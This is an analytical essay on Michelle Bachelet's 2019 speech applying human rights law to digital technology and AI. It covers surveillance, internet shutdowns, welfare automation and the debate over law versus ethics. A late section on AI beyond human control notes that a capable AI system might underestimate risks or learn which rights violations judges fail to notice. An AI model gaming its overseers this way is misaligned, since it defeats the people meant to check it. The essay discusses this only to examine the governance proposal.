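# Michelle Bachelet's 2019 speech "Human rights in the digital age: Can they make a difference?"

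## The occasion of the speech and the law it relied on

"Human rights in the digital age: Can they make a difference?" is a keynote speech that Michelle Bachelet, then the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave in New York on 17 October 2019. Bachelet argued that existing international human rights law should govern digital technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). That law consists of the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil the rights of individuals. She said of the digital revolution that "its unquestionable benefits do not cancel out its unmistakable risks." Elena Marmo quotes this passage in *Human Rights in the Digital Age* (2020), Social Watch's review of the autumn 2019 UN debates on technology.

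A speech of this kind binds nobody. Its force depended on the office behind it and on the law it invoked.

### The speaker and her office

Bachelet took office as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights on 1 September 2018. She had served two terms as president of Chile and had also been its defence minister. The University of Geneva's *Human rights in a new era* (2018), the notice for one of her early lectures as High Commissioner, adds that she trained as a doctor, specialised in paediatrics and public health, and was the first director of UN Women, the UN body for gender equality. Ruma Mandal, who introduced her at the London policy institute Chatham House in November 2019, cited as a further qualification that Bachelet had been a political prisoner and then a refugee during Chile's military dictatorship.

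The UN General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner for Human Rights in December 1993. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), gives the High Commissioner principal responsibility for the UN's human rights work. The High Commissioner makes recommendations to UN bodies, holds talks with all governments, offers technical help to states that ask for it, and should "play an active role" in preventing violations anywhere in the world. But the resolution leaves decisions and policy to bodies of member states: the General Assembly, the Economic and Social Council and the Commission on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council replaced in 2006. It also requires the High Commissioner to respect the sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction of states. In practice the High Commissioner can report, advise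 and criticise, but cannot make binding law, fine a company or order a ministry to stop using an algorithm, so Bachelet's 2021 call for a moratorium on high-risk AI was also a recommendation.

The effect of the High Commissioner's criticism depends on whether states act on it. Broecker and Freedman's *The Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2022) describes two cases with opposite results. After Venezuela's government ignored a request for access, Bachelet's predecessor, Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein, ordered an investigation conducted from outside the country. His office published reports in 2017 and 2018, and in September 2018 the Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on Venezuela. Zeid also began a series of reports on Kashmir, which Bachelet continued in 2019, but the Council took no action on them.

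Limited funding also constrains the office. According to Broecker and Freedman, it received $106.6 million from the UN's regular budget in 2019, just over 3 per cent of that budget. Another $179 million came from voluntary donations, $142 million less than the office had asked for. Governments tend to fund tasks they have assigned and to withhold core funds from inquiries the High Commissioner starts on her own initiative. No High Commissioner had yet served the two full four-year terms that the resolution allows. Broecker and Freedman attribute this partly to governments' hostility towards outspoken High Commissioners.

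### The event of 17 October 2019

The speech was the keynote of an event with the same title. The hosts were Amnesty International, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (CHRGJ) at New York University's law school, and the UN mandate of Philip Alston, then Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights. A special rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints to report on one subject or country. Alston was also a professor at the law school. The Guardian was the event's media partner.

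Bachelet gave the speech during the yearly session of the General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with social, humanitarian and cultural questions. Alston presented his report on the digital welfare state at the same session. He used the term for welfare systems that use data and algorithms to decide, police and deliver benefits. Bachelet also presented her annual report to the committee on 15 October and warned of growing challenges to human rights treaties, according to *Bachelet urges States to step up defence of human rights values* (2019) by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva organisation that follows UN meetings. Social Watch classes the event where she gave the speech two days later as a side event of the committee, meaning a meeting that takes place alongside the official business and adopts no text. Of the more than 60 resolutions that the committee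 adopted that session, one addressed technology.

Ed Pilkington, chief reporter of Guardian US, moderated the panel. The panellists were Bachelet; Alston; Kumi Naidoo, the secretary general of Amnesty International; Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who by then co-chaired the Economic Security Project, an American group that campaigns for a guaranteed income; and Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School. Zuboff had just published *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, a book about companies that collect data on people's behaviour to predict and steer it. The organisers counted company representatives among the participants, but no panellist spoke for a technology company or a government, the groups most likely to resist Bachelet's argument.

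In CHRGJ's *Human Rights in the Digital Age*, the organisers complained that digital innovation had moved too fast for most of the people it affected to reflect on it, let alone resist it. They wrote that many of the efforts to restrain it were "entirely voluntary, based in malleable conceptions of ethics", and relied on technical fixes promoted by the same firms those efforts were meant to restrain. They were criticising what are usually called AI ethics principles, which are voluntary statements of values for AI from companies, governments and professional bodies. The organisers contrasted these with law, democratic institutions and human rights, but left open the title's question of whether human rights can make a difference. They asked what insisting on human rights law achieves, what courts and other accountability bodies could contribute, and whose concerns the debate was leaving out.

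### The law behind the argument

The oldest text Bachelet relied on is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948 as a resolution, not a treaty. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) notes that the Declaration's drafters came from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India as well as from the Western powers. This history matters to the case that human rights are a common standard rather than a Western one. The Declaration's 30 short articles include rights to privacy, free expression, equal treatment and social security.

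Two treaties of 1966 turned most of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into obligations for the states that ratify them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the rights to privacy, free expression, peaceful assembly and a fair trial. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the rights to work, social security, health and education, and commits each state to realise these progressively, using the maximum of its available resources. Both matter for digital technology because a government can use software to watch a demonstration or to cut off a pension. In 2019 the United States and China, home to the largest technology companies, had each ratified only one of the covenants. The United States had not ratified the economic and social covenant, and China had not ratified the civil and political one.

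Committees of independent experts monitor these treaties and publish interpretations of them, called general comments. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), a paper on testing language models against human rights standards, describes these comments as authoritative "soft law", which guides how a treaty is read but is not itself a treaty. According to the paper, states carry the formal legal obligations, including a duty to ensure that private actors within their control or influence respect rights.

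Lawyers usually divide a state's human rights obligations into three duties. To respect a right, the state must not violate it, so its police may not track a journalist's phone without lawful grounds. To protect a right, it must stop others from violating it, for instance by banning hiring software that discriminates against women. To fulfil a right, it must take active steps, such as keeping an office open for benefit claimants who have no internet connection. A treaty between states reaches private companies through the duty to protect, and only if the state passes laws and enforces them.

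Few of these rights are absolute. A state may restrict many of them if the restriction has a basis in law (legality), is needed for a legitimate aim (necessity) and goes no further than that aim requires (proportionality). The civil and political covenant, for example, permits limits on expression only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.

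The test can be applied to an internet shutdown, such as a government cutting mobile data across a province during riots. If an official gave the order by telephone and no statute authorised it, the shutdown fails on legality. If a statute exists but the real purpose was to hide police violence, the shutdown has no legitimate aim. If the government did want to stop people organising attacks, it must still explain why it cut off a whole province, including hospitals and news sites, when it could have acted against particular accounts. The Internet Governance Forum's *Human Rights and Human Agency*, a chapter from the 2019 report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, reports 188 government-ordered shutdowns in 2018, up from 108 the year before. The test sets the questions and their order, but two honest judges may disagree about what was proportionate.

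Companies are not parties to the covenants, so the main text for them is the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously. Under these principles, states protect rights, companies respect them, and victims get a remedy. Companies are expected to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for the harm their business may do to people's rights. For the maker of a facial recognition system, this would mean asking, both before and after a sale, who the customer is and what the customer will do with the product. The principles are not binding, so a company that ignores them breaks no law unless national legislation imposes similar duties. This is awkward for an argument that prefers law to voluntary ethics, because the human rights standards that apply directly to technology companies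 are also voluntary. Unlike a company's own code, however, they were written by others and the company cannot change them.

All of this assumes that older human rights texts apply to new technology, a question the UN had settled well before 2019. In resolution 20/8 of 2012, the Human Rights Council declared that the rights people have offline must also be protected online. It has repeated the statement in a string of later resolutions, according to the Geneva Internet Platform, a Swiss-backed information centre on digital policy. The declaration establishes that the internet is subject to law, but gives little guidance on how a right to privacy or a fair hearing should work when software makes the decision. The High-level Panel, which fully accepted that human rights apply online, conceded in the same chapter that their application was in many cases "far from obvious".

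### Bachelet's earlier statements on technology

Bachelet's office was already working on digital rights before she arrived. It reported on government mass surveillance in 2014, and in September 2018, the month she took office, it published a second report on privacy, with minimum standards for data protection laws. In an open letter to her on her appointment, the digital rights group Access Now recalled its work with her predecessor and her staff on human rights in the digital age.

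She took up the subject within weeks. On 14 November 2018 she spoke at the University of Geneva during a Human Rights Week that, according to Geneva Academy's *The 2018 Human Rights Week* (2018), focused particularly on protecting rights in the digital age. The university had advertised a lecture on threats to multilateralism, but the published text, Bachelet's *Human Rights in a New Era* (2018), is subtitled "The digital landscape of rights" and begins with the questions this landscape would raise for everyone working on human rights. Three weeks later, for the Declaration's seventieth anniversary, she made the claim in its boldest form. She said in *70th Anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (2018) that the Declaration supplies "the principles we need to govern artificial intelligence", because its precepts are basic enough to fit every new dilemma. She did not explain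 there who would apply these principles to a given system or with what powers.

In April 2019 Bachelet visited Silicon Valley and met executives of Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, among others. On 24 April her office issued a press release, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights urges states to adopt "smart mix"* (2019) excerpts. In the release she asked states for a "smart mix" of measures to regulate new technologies. The phrase comes from the official commentary on the Guiding Principles, where it means a combination of mandatory and voluntary measures, national and international. She also announced a project to help technology companies put human rights principles into practice. This appears to be the B-Tech Project, for which her office published a scoping paper later that year.

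The press release also gives Bachelet's reasons for preferring human rights to ethics. She argued that governments around the world had already endorsed the human rights framework, while ethics differ between countries and cultures and are easier to misuse or ignore. In her view, companies left to write their own rules would have too much power and would produce inconsistent rules. Besides law, she wanted business, governments and civil society to find good policies together, and her project depended on the cooperation of the companies she had just visited.

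Two months later, in June 2019, she spoke in Tunisia at RightsCon, a large annual conference on technology and human rights. According to Digital Watch's *RightsCon 2019 discourses the impact of technology on society and human rights* (2019), she said that digital tools were helping to put human rights defenders, journalists, dissenters and oppressed minorities under surveillance, and stressed the importance of state regulation in keeping digital spaces open, inclusive, safe and just. Relying on states for this is difficult, since governments carry out much of that surveillance themselves.

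## The harms she described and the two ways regulation can fail

Bachelet based her case for applying human rights law to technology on the factual claim that "the digital revolution is a major global human rights issue." The only other sentence Marmo quotes from the keynote is the one about benefits not cancelling out risks, so the examples of benefits and harms below come from Bachelet's other 2019 statements, including a talk at Harvard the day after the keynote.

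### Benefits that do not cancel out risks

At Harvard, Bachelet called digital tools "extremely helpful to the human rights world". According to Lu's *UN High Commissioner of Human Rights Discusses Global Crises at Harvard IOP*, her example was using data streams to track and interrupt human trafficking. She also saw "a dark side to the digital landscape", where governments use surveillance tools to follow political dissidents and marginalised groups, including gay and transgender people.

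Both examples involve much the same capability: picking individuals out of large flows of data. In a simple cost-benefit analysis, rescuing enough trafficking victims would outweigh the persecution of some number of dissidents. Human rights law does not allow that trade, because each dissident has her own claim against the state. Rescuing victims can be a legitimate aim for restricting a right, but the restriction must still be proportionate.

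The benefits and the risks also tend to fall on different people. In a report published the following March, the United Nations (2020) said that new technologies could widen access to essential services and improve their quality. It added that countries, and groups within them, did not share the benefits equally, and that the same technologies could create new inequalities. For example, a patient may gain from an online clinic, but that does not compensate a pensioner who cannot get past an online form.

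### Surveillance, hate speech and biased software

Surveillance of dissidents affects their right to privacy. Zingg (2017) notes that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, home or correspondence. Surveillance also affects free expression, because people who expect the police to read their posts write fewer of them. Zingg cites figures that authorities in 38 countries had arrested people over social media posts in the past year, and that 27 per cent of internet users lived in countries where people had been arrested for publishing, sharing or "liking" something on Facebook. The second figure counts everyone who lives in such a country, so it measures how many people a government could threaten in this way and is a poor guide to how many it has arrested.

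Online hatred threatens equal treatment and, at worst, people's lives. In a November statement, *Governments need to step up action for human rights in business activities* (2019), Bachelet said that online hate speech and harassment were growing and might spill over into real-world violence. She was right to say "might", because researchers can count hateful posts fairly easily but find it much harder to show that the posts caused an attack that local politicians or armed groups were also encouraging.

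Her third concern was bias in software, which affects the right to equal treatment and, when employers use the software, the right to work. She attributed the bias to who writes the software, in remarks reported in 2019 by KSL, a broadcaster in Utah. She said that 80 per cent of algorithm developers in Silicon Valley were white men, and that very few developers were of Latin American or African descent. The 80 per cent figure seems too high, given the large number of Asian engineers there.

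The explanation is also incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights* (Saslow and Lorenz, 2019), a think tank paper published a month before the keynote, cites a recruiting algorithm at Amazon that showed bias against women. A program that learns from a company's past hiring will pick up whatever preferences shaped those decisions, and it can do so even if women wrote half the code. A more varied group of developers may be more likely to notice the fault, but only testing the program's output will show whether it is there. The Amazon case shows that such bias can occur in a large company's software, but not how common it is.

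### Regulating too little and too much

Regulation is the obvious response if the harms are real, but a state can also violate rights by regulating. Marmo presents Bachelet's keynote as echoing concerns that two special rapporteurs, Alston and David Kaye, raised before the Third Committee that autumn. Kaye, the rapporteur on freedom of expression, reported on online hate speech and described both failures to regulate and regulation that violates rights.

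States regulate too little when they leave companies to deal with hatred as they please. Kaye told the committee that hateful content spreads on the platforms because their business model and algorithms reward attention. He also said that all the companies had failed to adopt the policies based on human rights law that are expected under the UN Guiding Principles. He thought the term "hate speech" was part of the problem because it sounds like "just speech", which seems to discourage governments and companies from acting against real incitement to violence or discrimination.

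States regulate too much, or at least badly, when they make companies liable for whatever users post. Kaye said that new laws of this kind were failing basic standards. A company that faces a large fine for leaving an unlawful post online, but no penalty for deleting a lawful one, will delete anything doubtful. The law then restricts lawful speech and, as Kaye pointed out, gives these private companies more power over what the public may say.

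The replies showed how easily governments could misuse the shared goal of acting against online hate. China, Russia, Bahrain, the United States and Canada all supported it but meant different things by it. Canada, among others, warned of states that use accusations of hate speech to control their critics. China spoke of balancing citizens' expression with the rule of law. Kaye answered that mere compliance with a state's own law, which he called "rule by law", was not enough. The law itself has to meet human rights standards, so a parliament cannot satisfy the legality part of the three-part test just by passing a vague statute. In *The same rights that people have offline must also be protected online*, a statement to the Human Rights Council, the global civil society alliance CIVICUS accuses many states, including Council members, of abusing vague laws on online expression to target dissent.

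Any rule can be too lax or too strict, so the premise that regulation can fail in both directions is close to a truism. It is useful only with a standard for telling which failure has occurred. Bachelet had asked for a "smart mix" of measures but did not specify the proportions, so the phrase does not provide that standard. For speech, the three-part test is a better standard, and a shutdown of the whole internet is the clearest case to apply it to.

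### Shutdowns and the Kashmir blackout

The most widely used figures on internet shutdowns come from the #KeepItOn coalition, a group of organisations that works with Access Now. The coalition recorded 75 shutdowns in 2016 and 196 in 2018, according to SEENPM's *30 countries closed media and blocked internet access so far in 2019* (2019). India accounted for 67 per cent of the 2018 total, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now report reveals extent of internet shutdowns & documents increased pushback* (2019). The 2019 figure was at least 213, in 33 countries, according to GigaLaw's *Governments Shut Down Internet Access at Record Pace in 2019* (2020).

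These are counts of documented cases, so some of the rise may reflect more people watching for shutdowns. The UN digital cooperation panel's count for 2018 was similar, though the panel may have drawn on the same data. The counts also treat a shutdown of a few hours the same as one of several months, which matters for 2019 because Access Now's *2019 trends in internet shutdowns* describes shutdowns that year as longer. The trend lasted. UN News' *Internet shutdowns now ‘entrenched’ in certain regions, rights council hears* (2021) reports that a special rapporteur told the Human Rights Council of at least 768 government-ordered disruptions in more than 60 countries since 2016. About 190 of these, the rapporteur said, had affected peaceful assemblies.

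India cut communications in Kashmir in August 2019, when it revoked the region's special status. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, counts this as the region's 53rd blackout of the year in its appeal *HRC42 council action needed on internet shutdowns*. It found the legal basis unclear and said the authorities seemed to be obstructing access to remedies. If nobody affected can find out which law authorised the order, the blackout fails on legality, and the rest of the test could be skipped.

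A government has its best chance of justifying an internet shutdown when it argues necessity. Preventing violence is a legitimate aim, and the digital cooperation panel acknowledged that false rumours are especially dangerous in the hours after a terrorist attack. Other common justifications are weaker. Governments have shut down the internet to stop cheating in exams, which is hard to fit under national security, public order or any of the other aims for which the covenant allows limits on expression.

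ARTICLE 19 argued that shutdowns like the one in Kashmir are inherently disproportionate because they also interfere with health care and cause severe economic damage. Five special rapporteurs went further and called the Kashmir blackout a collective punishment without even the pretext of a crime. The proportionality argument is strong against a weeks-long blackout of a whole region but weaker against a one-night block on a single messaging service, where a court would have to look at the evidence of danger.

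### Alston's study of the digital welfare state

Governments often intend the harms of shutdowns and surveillance, but Alston (2019), in *Report of the Special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, examined a harm that governments present as an improvement. He drew on about 60 submissions from 34 countries, including 22 from governments, on expert meetings in Berlin and Princeton, and on what he had seen during official visits to the United States in 2017 and the United Kingdom in 2018.

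He described how governments use technology at different stages of a benefit claim. Claimants first have to prove who they are, increasingly with fingerprints or iris scans. India's Aadhaar system, the largest of its kind, covered more than 1.2 billion people and had become compulsory for receiving benefits. Software then decides whether claimants qualify. After Ontario automated this step in 2014, its auditor-general reported 1,132 errors in eligibility decisions and payment amounts, involving about $140 million. By then the province had spent $290 million on the system, and caseworkers reportedly resorted to subterfuge to get fair treatment for their clients.

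Software may also stop payments once they have started. In Australia, a jobseeker who missed a required activity could lose payments with no human involved in the decision. Sweden's employment service had to withdraw a complex digital system in 2018 because as many as 15 per cent of its decisions were probably wrong.

Governments also used software to score claimants for risk, for instance to detect fraud or decide how much help an unemployed person should get. Alston saw three problems with this: individuals are judged by how a wider group has behaved, the method is often secret, and the result can reinforce existing discrimination.

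The study is convincing evidence that such failures occur in both rich and poor countries, but weaker evidence of how often they occur. People and organisations with a complaint are more likely to answer a call for submissions, and Alston did not compare the software's error rates with those of the caseworkers it replaced. The Swedish figure is at least a rate, but the Ontario figure is only a count, and nobody can judge it without knowing how many decisions the system made.

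Alston's main charge was that digitisation had often come with deep cuts to welfare budgets, fewer eligible people, harsher sanctions and more intrusive conditions, all in the name of efficiency. The evidence is mostly that the two happened together, and a government determined to cut benefits could have done so using paper records. But this objection partly supports Alston, who held that the technology reflected political choices and was never neutral.

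He wrote that large technology companies operate in an almost "human rights free-zone", and that they and their supporters in government had worked to keep it that way. By his account, they argued that innovation needs freedom from regulation, that no universal values exist, that governments are too slow, and that the market regulates best. His best reply was that airlines, banks and drug companies could say the same about innovation and slow officials, yet governments had not let any of them regulate themselves to such a degree.

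The phrase is too strong as a description of the law, because technology companies were already subject to data protection and employment law in many countries. It is more accurate about international human rights law, which does not bind companies directly.

Alston's diagnosis was harsher than Bachelet's. In April 2019, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, she had spoken of "unforeseen" threats emerging from technological advances and announced plans to help technology companies build human rights principles into their work. Alston thought that many of the harms followed from what governments wanted, and that the companies designing welfare systems were deeply resistant to human rights standards.

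The remedy depends on whether the harm is accidental or intended. A company or ministry that looks for accidental harms in advance will usually want to fix them. But if a ministry adopted the software to pay fewer people, an assessment will only confirm that it does what the ministry intended. Alston also criticized his own side, writing that the human rights community had done "a very poor job" of persuading industry and government.

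### Which harms the law already covered

Most of the harms that Bachelet and the two rapporteurs described were already unlawful in 2019. The covenants and many national laws prohibited arbitrary surveillance, shutdowns without a legal basis and discrimination in hiring. The civil and political covenant also obliges states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. These rules lacked enforcement. Volker Türk, Bachelet's successor, later made the same point, saying that rights fully apply online but "the systems to protect them have yet to keep pace", according to Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference*.

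Courts had begun to apply this law to welfare technology, with mixed results. Alston reports that a Polish scheme for sorting the unemployed was struck down as unconstitutional. Kenya's High Court allowed a new biometric register only if registration was voluntary and the government did not make services depend on it. The government then reportedly threatened to exclude unregistered people from benefits or from voting. India's Supreme Court, weighing similar technology against similar rights, upheld Aadhaar with some caveats and found its intrusion on privacy "minimal".

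Other harms are unlawful but hard for a victim to prove. If a hiring program ranks a woman low, she usually learns only that she did not get the job. A claimant with a high fraud score may not know that the score exists. Each has a good legal case in principle, but would need access to the software's records to bring it.

A third group of harms has no single victim. When a platform's algorithm makes hateful posts slightly more visible to millions of people, no one user can show that the change injured her. Nor is there a single victim of the concentration of power that Irene Khan, Kaye's successor, described to the Human Rights Council in 2026. According to the Geneva International Centre for Justice, she warned that a small number of companies and state authorities increasingly influence how information is produced and distributed. Individual lawsuits are poorly suited to such harms. Human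 rights law can still address them through the state's duties to protect and fulfil rights, but only if legislators turn those duties into rules that a regulator can enforce without waiting for a victim to complain.

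## Whether existing human rights law is enough to govern AI

If the law already prohibited most of these harms, it might seem unnecessary to invent a new framework for AI. That was Bachelet's position. Across her speeches and statements of 2018 and 2019, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human rights law already applies to AI, so nobody builds or uses it in a legal vacuum.
2. Without regulation, governments and companies will use AI in ways that violate people's rights.
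3. Voluntary ethics cannot prevent this, because ethics differ between cultures and are easy to misuse or ignore.
4. Governments around the world have already endorsed human rights, and much of this framework binds them as law.
5. States and companies should therefore govern AI by building on human rights law.

Few of Bachelet's critics dispute that human rights law applies to AI or that unregulated AI can do harm. They disagree about whether she underestimated ethics and overestimated the law.

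### Law and voluntary ethics

In *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019) defended Bachelet's preference for law in detail. They called AI ethics an "empty vessel" that anyone, including the technology industry, can fill as they like. They also doubted that companies would keep to their own codes. Self-regulation has worked in a few industries where one company's failure hurts all the others, such as American nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident. Technology companies are instead racing each other to market, where the first to arrive may win most of the users, so a company that follows a costly code can lose to one that does not.

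UN bodies have also produced lists of values. The High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation proposed respect, transparency, sustainability and harmony, among others. Marmo found these commendable but pointed out that, unlike binding human rights obligations, they provide no basis for holding a government or company to account.

This argument compares enforced law with unenforced ethics. But professions can enforce their ethics. A doctor who breaks a medical code, for example, may lose the licence to practise. Governments can also ignore a human rights treaty for decades. Yeung and colleagues themselves complained that even civil society groups' AI proposals based on human rights paid little attention to enforcement. The case against voluntary codes therefore supports binding rules, but it does not show that those rules should be based on human rights.

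Yeung and colleagues relied on existing institutions for that. Courts and UN bodies have interpreted human rights for decades, and their rulings give a developer more guidance than a word like "fairness" does. But Brett Solomon, the executive director of Access Now, said in *Can human rights survive the digital age?* that the human rights framework is failing in the digital age, and also that it has been "remarkably resilient". He admitted that these statements were contradictory, but both can be true, because a law can remain a sound standard while governments fail to enforce it.

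### When rights conflict

Three months before the keynote, the philosopher Cansu Canca objected to replacing ethics with human rights. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argued that the Universal Declaration is widely accepted only because it is so general. People agree just as widely that health, justice and happiness are good. She thought the Declaration gave no guidance on the hard questions, which arise when two of these goods conflict.

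Canca's example was AI that diagnoses disease. An accurate system protects patients' lives, but its developers need medical records to train it, which threatens privacy. If they cannot find a technical way to protect both, Canca wrote, the Declaration leads to "a dead end", while moral philosophy still offers ways to proceed. A utilitarian would look for the policy that does the least harm overall. A follower of Kant would ask what consent requires when names have been removed from the records, and a theorist of social justice would compare the effects on different groups.

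Canca's objection is strong against the Declaration alone, although Article 29 does set out in general terms when a state may limit rights. The objection is weaker against human rights law as a whole. Yeung and colleagues replied to this kind of objection by pointing to the European Convention on Human Rights, which builds a test of legality, necessity and proportionality into many of its rights. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this test to a great many disputes. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) puts the number of the court's judgments at more than 60,000.

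In Canca's example of how a court would use the test, a health ministry orders hospitals to give patients' scans and records to a company building a diagnostic system. Nobody asks the patients, and one sues for breach of privacy.

The judge would begin with legality. If the ministry acted on an informal instruction and no law allows hospitals to hand over records for this purpose, the patient wins. If there is such a law, the ministry must show a legitimate aim, which is easy because protecting health is one. It must then show that the transfer was necessary. If the company could have trained an equally good system on records from volunteers, or on records with the names removed, the patient wins without the judge having to weigh privacy against lives.

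The judge considers proportionality only if the company needed the identifiable records. A company that must delete the records after training intrudes less than one that may keep them and sell them to insurers. The judge might allow the transfer with strict conditions on storage and resale, or find that the expected medical benefit is too speculative to justify it.

The test resolves many apparent conflicts before one right has to be weighed against another. But no treaty specifies how much loss of privacy an earlier diagnosis justifies, so the last step still requires the moral reasoning that Canca had in mind. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept this and say that courts blend several ethical theories with common-sense morality. They quote a British judge, Lord Hoffmann, who wrote in a 1993 case about life support that a decision should also rest on "acceptable ethical values". Courts have an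 advantage over philosophical discussion because they must reach a decision, which binds the parties.

Human rights law also forbids judges from weighing a few rights against other interests, the standard example being the right not to be tortured. For these rights, it gives a firmer answer than a utilitarian could.

Canca made a stronger point when she wrote that national laws bring in interpretations that are not universal. The Kenyan and Indian courts, for example, took different views of similar biometric systems. The European Convention gives more definite answers than the Declaration, but only European states belong to it. Defenders of human rights tend to cite the Declaration to show worldwide agreement and the European case law to show clear answers, but no single text offers both to the same degree.

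### What companies have to do

The lack of binding international duties on companies is a political choice, because states can impose such duties on parties other than themselves. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* gives the example of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which places obligations on individuals. Some countries, mainly in Europe, also apply constitutional rights directly to private parties, according to Bajgar and Horenovsky.

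Elsewhere, a person harmed by a company's software depends on the state's duty to protect. Some governments seem reluctant to use the powers this duty implies. Marmo records that after Kaye presented his 2019 report to the Third Committee, Lithuania asked how to "encourage" private entities to protect human rights. States can also pass laws and fine companies that break them.

A due diligence law would turn the voluntary process in the Guiding Principles into a legal duty. Bachelet called for "coherent policy and legislative action" within weeks of the keynote, in her *Opening Statement by Michelle Bachelet, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2019). She said that more companies were carrying out due diligence but that "unprincipled business practices" continued.

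If such a law only requires a company to publish a report, the company can describe the risks of its product and sell it unchanged. Yeung and colleagues proposed much stricter requirements for high-risk systems. The developer would have to consult the people the system may affect while the design can still change. If the risk to their rights was high, the developer would have to redesign the system, or even the business model, until the risk was tolerable. The developer would also have to continue testing after release and keep records from which an investigator could reconstruct what went wrong. An independent regulator would have powers to investigate and punish violations. Developers of low-risk systems would have lighter duties.

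Much of this comes from industries where failures can kill people, such as nuclear power, and it is uncertain whether it transfers well to human rights. Engineers have long tested for safety, but it is harder to specify in advance what counts as an unfair trial or an unjustified intrusion on privacy. Yeung and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme needed much more research.

### Harm to groups and countries

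Due diligence works best when a company can identify the people its product may harm, and is less suited to harms that have no one identifiable victim. Yeung and colleagues mention the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which political campaigners used data unlawfully harvested from millions of Facebook users to target voters. Any one user could complain of a fairly small breach of privacy, but the more serious concern was the fairness of elections.

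Human rights law has a partial answer, because some individual rights, such as the right to free and fair elections, protect things that people can only have together. But a regulator that restricted political targeting to protect this right would still need evidence that such targeting threatens elections, which is hard to get.

*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and considers harm to whole countries. It argues that cultural rights and the right to development require nations as well as individuals to have equal opportunities to help develop and use AI. It leaves open whether some models could become so basic to ordinary life that excluding people from them would violate their rights, as some lawyers already argue about electricity and the internet. It also notes the criticism that creating new human rights can affect existing ones.

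Caution is justified in applying existing human rights law to unequal access to AI. Bachelet's case rested on standards that governments had already accepted, and the more lawyers have to stretch those standards, the less they can rely on that acceptance.

### AI systems beyond human control

In all these examples, a government or company uses AI and can be held responsible for the result. Bachelet's public statements at the time were about such cases. A harder case is an autonomous system that causes harm its operators did not intend and cannot stop.

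Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life combined with the precautionary principle. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Under the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, governments should not delay preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when the harm could be irreversible. The paper cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

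The right to life is a more secure basis for this argument than the precautionary principle, whose exact content lawyers still debate, as Druzin and colleagues concede. Even if they are right, a duty to reduce the risk does not settle whether a government should license large models, limit their training or ban some of them.

Bajgar and Horenovsky propose that every sufficiently autonomous civilian AI system should itself treat certain human rights as constraints on any goal its owner gives it. They limit this to negative rights, which protect people from interference, such as the rights to life, property and freedom from torture. For example, a household robot should not injure anyone, but it makes little sense to require it to provide pensions.

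One proposal is to make "respecting rights" precise enough for engineers by counting a behaviour as compliant if a designated system of adjudication, such as a court, would judge it so. The AI system would learn to predict those judgments from case law, legal texts, human feedback and other sources. Before acting, it would estimate the risk that its plan violates a right. It would reject any plan whose risk exceeded a set threshold, and count the risk of any other plan against that plan.

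The penalty for violating a right has to be large enough that no reward makes a dangerous plan worthwhile. If the most a system can gain from its task is *R*, and the highest acceptable probability of a violation is *ε*, a penalty of *R*/*ε* makes any riskier plan worse than doing nothing. For example, if *R* is 100 points and *ε* is one in a thousand, the penalty is 100,000 points. A plan with a one in 500 chance of a violation then has an expected penalty of 200 points, twice the greatest possible gain. Bajgar and Horenovsky's published formula instead divides *R* by the probability that the system respects the right. This looks like a mistake, because requiring 99 per cent compliance would then produce a penalty barely larger than the reward.

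The calculation also depends on the system estimating risks honestly and accurately. A system that underestimates the risk by a factor of a hundred will go ahead with plans it should reject. And because the definition depends on what a court would decide, a capable system might learn which violations judges fail to notice. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest giving judges AI tools to keep up, but this helps only if the tools are reliable.

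Their proposal supports Bachelet's view that human rights contain usable principles for AI, but it goes well beyond existing law. It would need a new international convention, a body to interpret it and duties on developers that current treaties do not impose. It also leaves out the positive rights, such as social security, at stake in the welfare systems Alston studied.

### Whether AI models can apply human rights law

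Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal needs AI systems that can recognise a violation. In their informal trial, the language model GPT-3 correctly flagged a problem with a plan to make users more predictable by showing them conspiracy videos, though they did not present this as reliable evidence. In August 2026, *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* reported a more systematic pilot, HumRightsBench.

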